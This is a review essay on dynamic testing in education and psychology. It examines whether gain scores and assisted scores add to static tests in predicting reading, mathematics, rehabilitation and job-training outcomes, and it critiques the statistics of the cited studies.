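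The report should also define "gain", since some authors use the word for the score a child reaches with help, and it should list the other scores in the regression. The statement "The gain significantly improved prediction after controlling for the pretest" could be true of every row of the second table, where the gain's own correlation with achievement ranges from 0.28 to 0.01.

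## Evidence from the prediction of reading

Much of the evidence on what a dynamic test adds to a static one comes from studies of early reading. Grigorenko and Sternberg had little of this evidence when they reviewed dynamic testing in 1998. They criticized the field for vague concepts and slow procedures, and questioned its psychometrics, especially the reliability and interpretation of gain scores.

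Ten years later, Erin Caffrey, Douglas Fuchs and Lynn Fuchs reviewed 24 studies that used dynamic tests to predict achievement. Dynamic and static scores correlated about equally well with later achievement. But when researchers entered both into a regression, the dynamic scores explained variance in reading, writing and mathematics that the static scores did not. These findings are compatible because two tests that predict equally well may each measure something the other misses. Dynamic tests predicted achievement better when examiners gave standard help instead of adapting it to each child's errors, and better for children with disabilities than for other children.

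The 2008 review covered a very mixed set of tests. Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2022), in *Concurrent and predictive validity of dynamic assessments of word reading*, point out that it did not separate reading from mathematics or general cognition. It also grouped bilingual children with children at risk of learning difficulties, although bilingualism is not a risk factor.

### Eighteen studies of later reading

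Two reviews from 2022 deal only with reading. In one, *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?*, Dixon, Oxley and Nash (2022) asked whether dynamic tests can identify children who have a reading disorder or will develop one. In the other, the same group of researchers collected 18 studies that used a dynamic test to predict children's later reading after accounting for static scores.

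Most of the dynamic tests in these 18 studies taught either phonological awareness or decoding. Phonological awareness is the ability to notice and manipulate the sounds in spoken words, for example by saying "cat" without its first sound. Decoding is working out how to say a written word from its letters. Several researchers taught scripts that the children had never seen, such as Hebrew letters, Mandarin characters or patterns of dots and dashes, so that no child would start with an advantage.

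Beyond what static predictors explained, dynamic tests of phonological awareness explained another 4% to 21% of the variance in how accurately children later read words. Dynamic tests of decoding explained another 1% to 17%. The tests added less to the prediction of reading fluency, which also depends on speed, and several of those additions were not statistically significant. In studies that controlled for a range of static predictors, the median addition was about 5%.

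Explaining an extra 5% of the variance in later reading is a modest improvement. If static tests explain 45%, raising this to 50% increases the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.67 to 0.71. On a reading test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error of prediction falls from 11.1 points to 10.6.

Individual studies also give imprecise estimates of how much the dynamic test adds. With 120 children, the median sample size, an estimate of 5% is compatible with a true value from about 1% to 12%. The reviewers included only peer-reviewed articles in English, so the median estimate is too high if journals are less willing to publish studies in which the dynamic test adds nothing.

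Some of the largest figures in this literature are for the variance explained by all the predictors together, not the variance added by the dynamic score. Horbach and colleagues taught preschool children to link sounds with unfamiliar symbols and tested their reading three years later. Together with IQ, letter knowledge and age, the dynamic score explained 63% to 72% of the variance in reading fluency and 82% in reading comprehension. The dynamic score was the only significant predictor, but these percentages are still totals for all the predictors. The 82% is also hard to believe because it implies a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual comprehension, about as high as that between two equivalent passages of a standard reading-fluency test.

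Most of the evidence from the 18 studies is not about gain scores. Twelve of the studies used graduated prompts, and one recorded how well children learned the made-up names of cartoon animals. The reviewers classed only five as having a pretest, teaching and a posttest. Even those five did not necessarily use gains, because the reviewers' definition required teaching and a posttest but no pretest. (Their two reviews also classify one Canadian study differently.)

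### The average correlation with reading

*Dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2024) combined 192 results from 35 studies of children aged 4 to 10 and reported an average correlation of 0.49 between dynamic tests and measures of word reading. The paper labels this correlation g, a symbol that usually stands for a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. Anyone who mistook it for a group difference and converted it to a correlation would get only about 0.24.

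In the meta-analysis, dynamic tests had a correlation of 0.49 with reading, and the correlation was significantly weaker at ages 8 and 9 than among younger children. The meta-analysis did not compare dynamic and static tests as predictors, so it does not show that dynamic tests predict reading better.

The 2022 version of the analysis separated reading tests taken at the same time as the dynamic test from later ones. Dynamic tests correlated at 0.57 with later word reading and at 0.60 with static tests of the same skills taken at the same time as the dynamic tests. For phonological awareness, the correlation with static tests was 0.73. The researchers used one result from each study, and when a study offered several, they often chose the skill most closely tied to reading in theory. That may be one reason these figures are higher than 0.49.

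Dynamic tests overlap with static tests, which limits what they can add. In Stefanelli and colleagues' study of Italian first-graders, the number of words children repeated correctly at the first attempt correlated at 0.74 with a conventional test of the same skill. The dynamic score, which also gave credit for success with help, correlated with that test at 0.78. The two scores therefore measured much the same thing. The study did not follow the children to see which score better predicted their reading.

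### How strong the static tests are

The same dynamic test can appear to add a lot or almost nothing to the prediction of reading, depending on which static tests the researcher controls for. The table assumes a dynamic test that correlates at 0.57 with later reading. The middle row also uses the correlation of 0.60 between dynamic and static tests, while the other figures are illustrative. For simplicity, the calculation treats each set of static tests as a single score.

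| Static tests in the regression | Correlation with later reading | Correlation with the dynamic test | Variance explained by the static tests | Added by the dynamic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test on which many children score zero | 0.30 | 0.40 | 9% | 24% |
| One good test | 0.57 | 0.60 | 32% | 8% |
| A broad set of tests | 0.70 | 0.70 | 49% | 1% |

Two studies of morphological awareness, the understanding of how words are built from parts such as "beast" and "beastly", show a similar contrast. Hamavandi and colleagues tested Iranian teenagers who were learning English. After a static test of morphological awareness, the dynamic test explained another 33% of the variance in reading comprehension. In Chile, Navarro and Mourgues-Codern controlled for how well pupils already understood what they read, and their dynamic test added only 4% to 5%. The addition was no longer significant once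 they also controlled for nonverbal reasoning. The pupils differed in age and language too, but an earlier score on the outcome itself is usually a much harder predictor to improve on than a single related skill. (A second Chilean study, which combined three dynamic subtests, did find a significant addition after both controls.)

One of the most demanding of the 18 studies followed 318 first-graders. In the autumn, examiners used graduated prompts to teach them to read nonwords such as "vop", "vope" and "vopping". Their scores explained only an additional 1% of the variance in reading comprehension the following spring, after controls for letter naming, naming speed, phonological awareness, vocabulary, listening comprehension, reading fluency, IQ and attention. The scores also improved the prediction of word reading accuracy, but did not significantly improve the prediction of word reading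 fluency.

The same study suggests that little was left for the dynamic test to explain because it overlapped with the language and IQ tests. A factor analysis, which groups tests whose scores rise and fall together, placed it with those tests and relatively apart from letter knowledge and naming speed. A school that already knew its pupils' IQ and language scores would therefore have had much of the information in the dynamic test.

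Few schools have eight other scores for every six-year-old, so the larger improvements in prediction over one or two static tests may be closer to what a school would see. But most of the dynamic tests in the 18 studies took 15 to 20 minutes per child, and a school could use that time for another static test. The 1% result shows that the dynamic score contained new information, though it would change very few decisions about individual children.

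### Beginners, floor effects and the skill being taught

Several of the 18 studies reported floor effects in their static tests, which leave more variance for a dynamic test to explain. But a dynamic test can improve prediction even when the static tests have no floor effect. Two Danish researchers gave 160 kindergarten children static tests of letter knowledge and phonological awareness that had no floor effect. The children then retried the phonological awareness items they had got wrong, with graduated prompts. The number of prompts explained another 7% of the variance in word reading at the end of kindergarten and another 3% in November of first grade. By the end of first grade, the additional variance explained was no longer significant.

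A test that more closely resembled reading gave better results. Gellert and Elbro (2017), in *Try a little bit of teaching*, taught 171 kindergarten children three new letters and how to blend their sounds, then asked them to read new words made from those letters. The score improved the prediction of reading difficulties at the end of first grade, even after controls for letter knowledge, phonological awareness, naming speed, early word reading, vocabulary and nonverbal IQ, a longer list than in the study with 160 children. Because the test was in effect a short reading lesson, it is not surprising that it predicted how children would respond to longer reading instruction.

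When researchers give the test also matters. In another study by Gellert and Elbro, a dynamic decoding test added 3% to 5% to the prediction of second-grade reading difficulties when children took it in kindergarten, but only 1% to 3% when they took it in first grade. By then, the children had received some months of reading lessons, and ordinary tests could measure how much they had learned.

The added prediction does not always fade with time. Before reading lessons began, Poulsen and Elbro taught 137 Danish children the made-up names of three cartoon animals: sput, laf and ky. How well the children learned the names added 2% to the prediction of their word reading in first grade. It added 6% to the prediction of their nonword reading in fifth grade, even after controlling for their decoding in first grade.

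In *Predicting Reading Problems*, Petersen, Gragg and Spencer studied American children who had taken a very short dynamic test in kindergarten, in which they learned to read four nonsense words. Among White children, the share of variance in reading difficulties that the test explained beyond static tests fell from 7% in second grade to 2% in fifth grade, while among Hispanic children it rose from 5% to 14%.

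One possible explanation is that static tests underrated Hispanic children who had heard less English at home, which left more for the dynamic test to predict. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues, in which dynamic tests correlated about as strongly with reading among bilingual children as among monolingual ones. If dynamic tests work equally well in both groups, any added advantage they have over static tests for bilingual children must come from static tests working less well for those children. But few studies have tested bilingual children, and none of the 18 was designed to compare how well dynamic tests predicted later reading in the two groups.

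The result can also depend on which kind of reading a researcher predicts. Caffrey (2006), in *A comparison of dynamic assessment and progress monitoring*, compared a dynamic test with short weekly reading tests. Among 95 first-graders, the dynamic test explained the most unique variance in the reading of words and nonwords. The weekly tests best predicted reading fluency, through both the child's starting level and the rate of improvement over five weeks. Among 25 kindergarten children, the starting level on the weekly tests was the best predictor of all four outcomes. This conflicts with the idea that dynamic tests have their greatest advantage with the youngest children, although the kindergarten sample is too small to show much.

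### Identifying children at risk

Schools often want to know which children need extra help and don't need a prediction of each child's exact reading score. A screening test's sensitivity is the share of children with reading difficulties whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of the other children whom it doesn't flag. Flagging children at a lower level of risk raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so researchers also report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the test will rate a randomly chosen child with reading difficulties as at higher risk than a randomly chosen child without them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

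Dixon and colleagues found 15 studies that used dynamic tests in this way. Predictions that included a dynamic decoding test typically had an AUC of at least 0.8, with sensitivity and specificity of around 80% or more. In one of the best results, Compton and colleagues combined a dynamic decoding test with four static tests of first-graders and reached an AUC of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 91%. Adding the dynamic test improved prediction significantly over the static tests alone, but so did adding five weeks of progress monitoring. The dynamic test's main advantage was that it took a single session.

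Dynamic tests of phonological awareness did less well. In a study by Bridges and Catts, a static test in which children removed sounds from words had an AUC of 0.61, and a dynamic version had an AUC of 0.69. Combining the two brought almost no further improvement. In a second sample, the dynamic test no longer significantly predicted word reading when the researchers controlled for a timed test of identifying first sounds.

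Dixon and colleagues concluded that combining static and dynamic tests usually gave the best results, though the margin over the better dynamic tests alone was small. They count the study by Petersen and colleagues as support, but Petersen and colleagues report that adding static measures made their classification worse, and that the short dynamic test alone could predict decoding difficulties up to six years ahead with roughly 75% to 80% accuracy.

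Even a test that meets the usual standard makes many mistakes when reading difficulties are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children will have difficulties, and a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. It will flag 80 of those 100 children and 180 of the other 900, so fewer than a third of the flagged children will have difficulties. That error rate may be acceptable if flagged children are given some extra teaching, but the test would be a poor basis for a diagnosis.

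Many of the accuracy figures are also imprecise because the samples were small. Dixon and colleagues cite a recommendation to test about 200 children, including 20 with difficulties, when a tenth of the population is affected. Ten of the 15 studies tested fewer children than that. Several also recruited extra at-risk children, so their results may not apply to an ordinary classroom.

The evidence on bilingual children is promising but thin. In a 2016 study by Petersen, Allen and Spencer, static tests at the start of kindergarten identified about half of the children who had reading difficulties at the end of first grade, but only about a third of the Hispanic children with such difficulties. The dynamic scores identified at least 87% of the Hispanic children with difficulties. However, high sensitivity alone doesn't show that a test is accurate, because a test can achieve it by flagging nearly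 every child.

### Comparing gain scores with other dynamic scores

An earlier study with the same kind of test compared a raw gain with other scores from the same session. The researchers tested 63 bilingual Latino kindergarten children in Ogden, Utah, all at risk for language impairment. Each child tried to read four nonsense words (tad, zad, nad and kad). The examiner spent less than three minutes teaching the words and then asked the child to read them again.

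The researchers calculated three scores. Raw gain was the increase in the number of sounds read correctly. Normalised gain was the share of the possible improvement that the child achieved. A third score, which they called modifiability, combined the reading strategy the child used on the posttest (1 to 4 points) with the examiner's rating of how easily the child had responded to teaching (0 to 2 points).

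Near the end of first grade, the researchers gave three reading tests to the children who were still in the district. Forty-eight children took two of the tests, and 38 took the third. The raw gain did not correlate significantly with any of the tests. The normalised gain correlated significantly with all three, but modifiability had the strongest correlations, from 0.46 to 0.51. Once the prediction included modifiability, the normalised gain added at most 1% to the variance explained.

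We would expect this from the algebra if children who already knew some letters had less to gain and later read better. But the study is too small to show that raw gain is truly the worse predictor. With 48 children, a correlation of up to about 0.28 would not have been statistically significant.

The modifiability score also partly reflected what children could do before any teaching. Twenty-two of the 63 children, about a third, could already read at least three-quarters of the words or sounds on the pretest. The examiners stopped the test there, without teaching them, and gave them the highest modifiability score, 6. The regressions did not control for a static test, so they can't show how much of the prediction came from the response to teaching.

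Modifiability flagged all the children who later had difficulties in reading fluency (specificity 80%) or word recognition (specificity 88%). The static school tests had flagged 60 of the 63 kindergarten children, too many to be useful for deciding whom to help. However, modifiability's perfect sensitivity is weak evidence because the sample was small. If seven children had difficulties and the test identified them all, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 59%.

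The examiners' ratings seem to have improved prediction. With the reading strategy score alone, sensitivity stayed the same, but specificity fell to between 62% and 76%. The examiners may have noticed signs of learning that a count of correct sounds did not measure. They may also have noticed attention, confidence or existing knowledge, any of which could predict later reading.

O'Connor and Jenkins also found that the choice of score mattered. They taught first-graders to split words into their first sound and the rest. When they included a static phonological score in the prediction, they identified 30% of the children who later had reading difficulties. They identified 31% when they replaced that score with the total score on the dynamic test, and 53% when they replaced it with the number of trials a child needed to master the task.

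In one of the few studies with a true gain score, Swanson gave ten-year-olds memory tasks and subtracted their initial score from the score they reached with hints. The initial score explained the most variation in which children had a reading disorder. The number of hints explained another 21% and the gain another 10%. In a second study, Swanson found that the score reached with hints was the only significant predictor, at 5%. This change of predictor means little, because once the initial score is included, the gain and the assisted score add the same amount to the prediction. Both studies measured reading and memory at the same time, so neither tested prediction of later reading. Even current readers were classified poorly. Swanson and Howard later found that a combined dynamic memory score improved the prediction of reading and mathematics beyond verbal IQ and the initial memory scores.

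Across studies, graduated prompts seem to predict reading better than tests with a pretest, teaching and a posttest. In *Characteristics of Dynamic Assessments of Word Reading Skills*, Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2024) found that scores from graduated prompts had significantly stronger correlations with reading. The skill tested may explain some of this difference, because researchers have often used graduated prompts to test phonological awareness, which also correlated more strongly with reading than learning the links between symbols and sounds did. In the studies of children at risk, Dixon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the formats.

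Scores from tests that give hints do not always predict growth in reading either. Gruhn and colleagues gave Dutch pupils in third to fifth grade a computerized test with questions on 25 texts. After a wrong answer, the computer gave one hint, such as a picture of a word's meaning or a highlighted part of a sentence, and the pupil tried again. The pupils' first answers predicted how much their reading comprehension would grow, but their second answers, which the researchers had included to measure learning potential, did not.

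## Evidence from mathematics, reasoning tests, patients and job applicants

In mathematics, as in reading, researchers have mostly scored how much help children need and rarely the gain. Seethaler and colleagues (2012) taught 184 American first-graders unfamiliar mathematics near the start of the school year and recorded how much help each child needed. The children also took ordinary tests of number knowledge, language and reasoning. Near the end of the year, the researchers tested calculation and word problems separately. The amount of help needed was the strongest single predictor of word-problem scores. It also helped to predict calculation scores, but a quick test of comparing numbers predicted them better.

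This difference makes sense. First-grade calculation is largely a practised routine, so children who already know their numbers well will probably do well at it. To solve a word problem, a child has to work out an unfamiliar situation, which is closer to what the dynamic test requires.

In *Dynamic Assessment of Algebraic Learning in Predicting Third Graders' Development*, Fuchs, Compton and colleagues (2008) studied 122 children over a school year. In the autumn, the children took a dynamic test of algebra and ordinary tests of language, reasoning, attention, calculation and word problems. The researchers then randomly assigned them to 16 weeks of either conventional teaching on word problems or a well-evidenced programme. On problems close to those in the programme, the type of teaching was enough to account for the results. On less similar problems, the dynamic score helped to predict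 who did well, along with language and earlier mathematical skill. How children respond to a short lesson may therefore matter most when they have to go beyond what they have been taught.

A later analysis of the same 122 children looked at which of them scored in the lowest quarter on word problems in the spring. With the cut-off set to catch 87.5% of these children, an ordinary word-problem test from the autumn also wrongly flagged many others. Adding the dynamic score reduced these false alarms.

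Schools also need to know whether a longer ordinary test would improve prediction as much as a dynamic test. IES's *Dynamic Assessment to Predict First Graders' Mathematics Development* (2009), a US government summary of the grant behind Seethaler's research, describes a planned comparison. Researchers would give 500 first-graders a brief ordinary test, a longer ordinary test and a dynamic test, then check whether adding the longer test, the dynamic test or both to the brief test better predicted mathematics difficulties. Seethaler's 2012 results are encouraging because the dynamic score improved prediction even when added to a broad test of early mathematics.

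### Analogies and school results

In another part of the thesis on picture analogies, Stevenson compared several scores from one dynamic test. The 253 Dutch children were mostly six to eight years old, and none had a diagnosed learning disability. (Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs had found the clearest advantage for dynamic tests among children with disabilities.) All 253 children had training with graduated prompts between pretest and posttest. The criterion was the children's grades, from A to E, on national tests of mathematics and reading. They took these tests three weeks before the dynamic test, six months later and a year later.

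The table shows each score's correlation with mathematics grades. Stevenson does not report correlations for the posttest, but they can be estimated from the others because posttest ability is the sum of pretest ability and the gain. A positive correlation for prompts means that needing fewer prompts went with better grades.

| Score on the analogy test | Maths three weeks earlier | Maths six months later | Maths a year later |
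|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Gain | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Posttest (estimated) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Few prompts needed | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The gain correlated less strongly with mathematics than the pretest did on all three occasions, and after a year it barely correlated at all. Stevenson still concluded that the gain was the better predictor, based on a regression that included the pretest, the gain, the number of prompts and a task in which the child made up a puzzle for the examiner. In that regression, the gain and the number of prompts significantly predicted mathematics, but the pretest did not.

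The prompts explain much of this reversal. They correlated at −0.72 with the pretest, because children who started well needed little help, so the prompts already provided most of the information about starting level. If the posttest replaced the gain in the regression, its weight would be 0.76 and the pretest's would be −0.74, which are almost equal and opposite, as in a raw gain. Subtracting the pretest was therefore reasonable once the prompts had accounted for what children could already do.

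For reading, the gain was the only significant predictor in the regression. It correlated at 0.17 with reading grades just before the dynamic test and at 0.20 six months later, while the pretest's correlations were below 0.10. The gain could outperform the pretest because the pretest was almost unrelated to reading. But a correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variance in grades, and after a year the correlation had fallen to 0.01.

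The prompts predicted mathematics much better than the gain did. By the formula for two predictors, the pretest alone explains about 11% of the variance in mathematics grades six months later. Adding the gain raises this to about 21%, while adding the prompts instead raises it to about 29%. After a year, the gain adds only about 2 percentage points to the variance explained by the pretest, and the prompts add about 10.

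However, the pretest is a weak baseline, because the school already had the children's earlier mathematics grades, which correlated at 0.78 with their grades six months later and at 0.60 with their grades a year later. Stevenson's regressions did not use these earlier grades as a predictor. If they had, the prompts would have added only about 2 percentage points at either time, and the gain less than 1. These estimates are rough, because the correlations come from overlapping groups of children and only 138 children had a mathematics grade after a year. They suggest that a school would learn little new about future mathematics grades from 80 minutes of individual testing.

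A later paper by Stevenson and three colleagues, *Working Memory and Dynamic Measures of Analogical Reasoning* (2014), used the posttest instead of the gain. Among 188 children, the posttest and the amount of feedback needed in training predicted reading and mathematics at two points in a school year, even when verbal working memory (the ability to hold and process spoken information) was included as a predictor. This is a stronger comparison than the pretest alone, but the study did not control for earlier achievement.

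### A similar test with puppets

Stad (2018), in *Dynamic testing and cognitive flexibility*, used the same general design with a different task. About 200 Dutch six- and seven-year-olds had to work out which puppet came next in a series. Stad considered raw gains unreliable and instead sorted the children into learners, nonlearners and high scorers. The study also had a practice-only group, which joined dots while the others had training. Even without training, 26% of this group counted as learners, compared with 58% of the trained children.

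Of the trained learners, 63% had above-average mathematics results, compared with 47% of the trained nonlearners. With 72 learners and 43 nonlearners, the difference could be due to chance. But the learners had started lower, solving an average of 3.5 of the 12 pretest items compared with 5.0 for the nonlearners, which makes their results more impressive. In a regression that included the pretest, the learner and nonlearner categories significantly improved the prediction of mathematics results.

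Stad's more detailed figures give less support. The estimated effect of the categories on getting a top mathematics result rather than a bottom one is 1.60, with a standard error of 1.20. Stad marks it as highly significant, but an estimate only 1.3 times its standard error would normally not be significant.

The number of prompts was a more convincing predictor. With the pretest held constant, each extra prompt reduced the odds of a top rather than a bottom mathematics result by 23%. Stad also gave the children a card-sorting test and counted how often they kept using a rule after it had changed. The learner categories added nothing to a regression that already included these errors and the number of prompts.

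### Potential in Tanzania and growth in reading

In a study published in 2002, Robert Sternberg, Elena Grigorenko and colleagues tested 358 children aged 11 to 13 near Bagamoyo, in rural Tanzania. The tasks involved sorting, reasoning from statements, and finding an answer by asking yes-or-no questions. The children took a pretest, were taught strategies for the tasks for less than an hour, and then took a posttest. Sternberg later reported that pretest and posttest scores correlated at only about 0.3, and that posttest scores better predicted performance on other cognitive tests.

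A correlation this low could mean that the teaching revealed differences in learning ability, or only that the children had found the pretest confusing. If both tests had a reliability of 0.80 and equal spreads, the gain would have a reliability of 0.71. If confusion lowered the pretest's reliability to 0.50, the gain's reliability would fall to 0.50 too, and the posttest might predict better just because the children now understood the tasks. That would still be a good reason to teach children before testing them, but it would not show that the size of the improvement measures their potential. The other cognitive tests were also a less demanding criterion than school achievement years later.

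The same researchers ran a much larger American project, with about 1,500 fourth-graders from four ethnic groups. Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups*, report that dynamic teaching of mathematics tended to narrow the achievement gap between minority and other students. This is evidence about teaching rather than prediction, since a method can raise a disadvantaged group's scores even if its tests are no better at predicting which members will do well.

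A longer study, *Predictive validity of dynamic testing and working memory* (Swanson and Orosco, 2011), followed 78 children with and without reading disabilities for three years. Their average age was 11.6. The children did working-memory tasks unaided, then with hints, then after the hints had stopped. The researchers call the last of these scores the maintenance score. Their "gain score", as in the study by Swanson and Howard, is simply the score with hints.

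Maintenance scores significantly predicted growth in reading comprehension and vocabulary. Scores with hints, and the number of hints needed, instead predicted growth in how fluently the children read nonwords. Remembering a strategy may matter for comprehension, while responding to immediate help may matter for decoding. But with 78 children, several memory scores and several outcomes, chance could easily determine which score significantly predicts which outcome. Swanson and Orosco describe the results as preliminary.

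### Capacity estimated from years of test scores

Most schools already test their pupils every year. Denis Dumas and Daniel McNeish use these repeated scores to estimate each student's capacity, the level at which the student's growth would flatten out. In Psych Learning Curve's *3 new reasons why US educational tests should be dynamic*, they report that capacity estimates from people's school years predicted their scores at age 72 "three times better" than static high school tests did.

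One curve that they have used for this purpose has the formula:

start + (capacity − start) × t / (h + t)

Here t is the time since the first test and h is the time the student takes to get halfway from the starting score to capacity. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 20 points and both reach 60 after four years. Anna has a capacity of 100 and takes four years to get halfway there. Ben has a capacity of 80 and takes two years.

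| Years since the first test | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 36 | 40 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 73 | 68 |

A gain calculated from only the first and last scores would be 40 for both students, so it would not distinguish them. The growth curve also uses the scores in between, which show that Ben improved faster at first and is slowing down sooner. Using more tests also reduces the effect of bad luck on any one of them. Because capacity is a level rather than an increase, a student who starts high and improves little can have a high capacity. The estimate therefore keeps the existing ability that a gain score subtracts. In this respect it is closer to an assisted score, except that the help is years of schooling, which differ from child to child.

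These estimates can be fragile. In the example, the gap between Anna's and Ben's scores is never much more than 4 points during the first four years, but their capacities differ by 20. Ordinary measurement error could hide or reverse such a small gap. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because different curves can fit the same early scores well and level off at different heights. The method uses data from other students to steady its estimates, which helps with measurement error but does not correct for a wrong curve.

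The claim about age 72 comes from records of 494 people in California whom researchers had followed since early childhood. McNeish, Dumas and Kevin Grimm (2020) fitted growth curves to verbal scores up to age 20 and used them to predict verbal scores in adulthood. Estimated capacity explained 43% of the variance in adult scores, while ordinary ability estimates from the same early tests explained 16%. "Three times better" thus refers roughly to variance explained. The typical prediction error would be about 18% smaller with estimated capacity than with ordinary ability estimates.

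This result is impressive because the researchers kept the adult scores out of the model until they tested its predictions. But 16% is a weak baseline. In Scotland, Ian Deary and colleagues (2000) gave 101 people aged 77 the same intelligence test they had taken at 11. The two scores correlated at 0.63, so one ordinary childhood test explained about 40% of the variance in old-age scores. Using the same test twice probably raised the correlation, whereas the Californian records combined different tests. Even so, the advantage of capacity estimates might be much smaller where ordinary tests are better.

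Dumas and McNeish also rescored the three-part examinations that American doctors must pass, and report that the new scores identified who would care for patients effectively as interns. Three scores per person are few for this method, because a curve with a start, a capacity and a speed has three unknowns and could pass exactly through almost any three rising scores that level off. A doctor's own scores could then not be used to check whether the curve had the right shape.

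### Patients in rehabilitation

Clinicians have reason to want a measure of learning potential because a patient with a brain injury or schizophrenia may do badly on an ordinary cognitive test but still benefit from a rehabilitation programme, which consists largely of teaching.

Boosman and colleagues later reviewed 24 studies of dynamic tests in adults with cognitive impairments. The studies used 11 tests, most often versions of the card-sorting test. They measured learning potential by posttest scores, gains, residual gains or categories such as learner and nonlearner. Six studies followed patients over time, and in five of them learning potential significantly predicted rehabilitation outcomes. Four studies examined whether the dynamic test added anything to conventional tests, and three found that it did.

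These counts are encouraging, but they reveal little about how much the dynamic tests added. In a study of about 40 patients, such as the German work-rehabilitation study by Watzke and colleagues, a new predictor has to explain about a tenth of the remaining variance to be statistically significant. Small studies that report a significant contribution from a new predictor therefore tend to overestimate it. The problem is worse when researchers can choose between a gain score, a posttest score and a set of categories, because they have several chances to find a significant result.

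Watzke and colleagues reported in 2009 that adding learning potential to basic cognitive performance improved the prediction of vocational rehabilitation in schizophrenia. Such findings do not necessarily favour gains over assisted scores. On the card test, most learners and nonlearners start with low scores and the learners finish with much higher ones, so comparing the two groups is much like comparing patients by their posttest scores.

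### Trainability tests for job applicants

Employers face a similar question when they hire people who have not yet learned the job. Sylvia Downs and colleagues in Britain developed trainability tests for this purpose. An instructor teaches the applicant a small part of the job, such as sewing a simple item or cutting a wood joint, and then watches the applicant do it alone. The instructor counts the errors and usually rates how easy the applicant would be to train.

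A trainability test has no pretest, so its score is an assisted score, and applicants who have done similar work before keep their advantage. This is sensible if the employer only wants to know who will do well, but it makes the test less useful for measuring learning potential, because an experienced applicant who learns nothing from the instructor can outscore a beginner who learns quickly.

In a meta-analysis, Robertson and Downs (1989) found that trainability tests predicted success in training better than they predicted later job performance. We would expect this, because the tests closely resemble the first days of a training course. Later performance also depends on dependability, motivation and experience, which a short lesson barely tests, and slow learners may have caught up by then. Supervisors' ratings can also be unreliable, which lowers their correlation with any test.

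The natural comparison for a trainability test is a work sample, in which applicants do part of the job without first being shown how. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, concluded that work samples, reputed to be among the best predictors of job performance, predict it less well than people had thought. They put the average correlation at about 0.33, compared with 0.54 in an influential earlier review. Any added value of the teaching therefore has to be measured against 0.33.

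Few studies have given the same people both a test that includes teaching and one that doesn't. In one New Zealand study, researchers correlated students' scores on trainability tests, which include teaching, and work samples, which don't, with their grades in a second-term test. All the scores predicted the grades, but the number of errors on the work sample predicted them best. The study may underestimate how well trainability tests predict grades, because the tutors who gave them had little experience with them and knew work samples better. Trainability scores also contain error if an instructor teaches some applicants more clearly than others, a problem that work samples avoid.

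## Rival explanations of the added prediction

When a dynamic test score improves a prediction made from static scores, researchers often treat this added prediction as evidence that the test measures learning potential. This inference assumes that only learning potential could explain the improvement.

Studies of reading and mathematics give reasonable support for the claim that dynamic tests add to the prediction from static tests, although the improvement is often small. The claim that only learning potential could explain the improvement is weaker. A dynamic test usually gives the child a second attempt, and its task may be closer to schoolwork than the static test's. The static test may also be a poor one. Any of these could produce added prediction even if children did not differ in learning potential.

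### A second measurement of the same ability

Suppose children differ in only one relevant ability, which correlates at 0.70 with later achievement. A perfect measure of this ability would explain 49% of the variance in achievement. A static test with a reliability of 0.60 would explain only 29%, because 40% of the variance in its scores is error. A second test of the same ability would have different random errors, so using both scores would improve the prediction.

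| Reliability of the first test | Reliability of the second test | Variance explained by the first test | Added by the second test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 29% | 7 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 29% | 12 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 39% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 44% | 2 |

With 120 children, the median sample size in the studies of later reading, an addition of 7 percentage points would almost always be statistically significant, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a sign of learning potential. The second row shows what might happen if a lesson mainly clarifies the instructions. The posttest is then more reliable than the pretest and adds 12 points, but it still measures only the original ability.

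The median addition in the reading studies that controlled for a range of static tests was about 5%, which falls within the table's range. But those studies had several static scores, which would average out chance errors, so a second measurement would probably have added less there than it does in the table.

The best way to separate the effect of teaching from that of retesting is to retest a comparison group without teaching it. If the untaught group's posttest improves prediction as much as the taught group's, the teaching added nothing to the prediction.

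### Groups retested without teaching

The feasibility study by Hendriks and colleagues had two randomly formed groups of this kind, one that practised without hints and one that did nothing between the two tests. The test proved hard to use. Of 51 patients, two gave up and technical failures made the data from another nine unusable, and sessions took up to two and a half hours. The table shows the results for the remaining 40. The last two columns are estimates based on the published standard deviations, correlations and internal consistencies.

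| Group | Patients | Average gain (out of 10) | Correlation of pretest and posttest | Standard deviation of gains | Reliability of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14 | 3.57 | 0.61 | 3.0 | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| Practice | 15 | 2.60 | 0.88 | 1.7 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Retest only | 11 | 2.18 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 0 to 0.27 |

Patients who had training gained on average about one problem more than those who practised, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: roughly one problem fewer to three more).

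The reliability estimates use an internal consistency of 0.79 for the pretest, which the researchers calculated for the whole sample, and the published range of 0.81 to 0.91 for the posttest. The estimates rest on the assumptions that these figures apply to each group and that errors on the two tests are unrelated. Luck that lasts a whole session probably makes the estimates too high, and related errors could make them too low. At the lower end of the posttest range, the formula gives a slightly negative reliability for the practice group, which is impossible and shows how rough the estimates are.

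The trained patients' gains varied more and appear more reliable, as we would expect if training revealed real differences in how people respond to help. But with only 14 patients, their pretest–posttest correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.86, so the reliability of their gains is very uncertain. Hendriks and colleagues call the difference in correlations between the training and practice groups a "statistical trend" (p = 0.055), but that p-value is one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.11.

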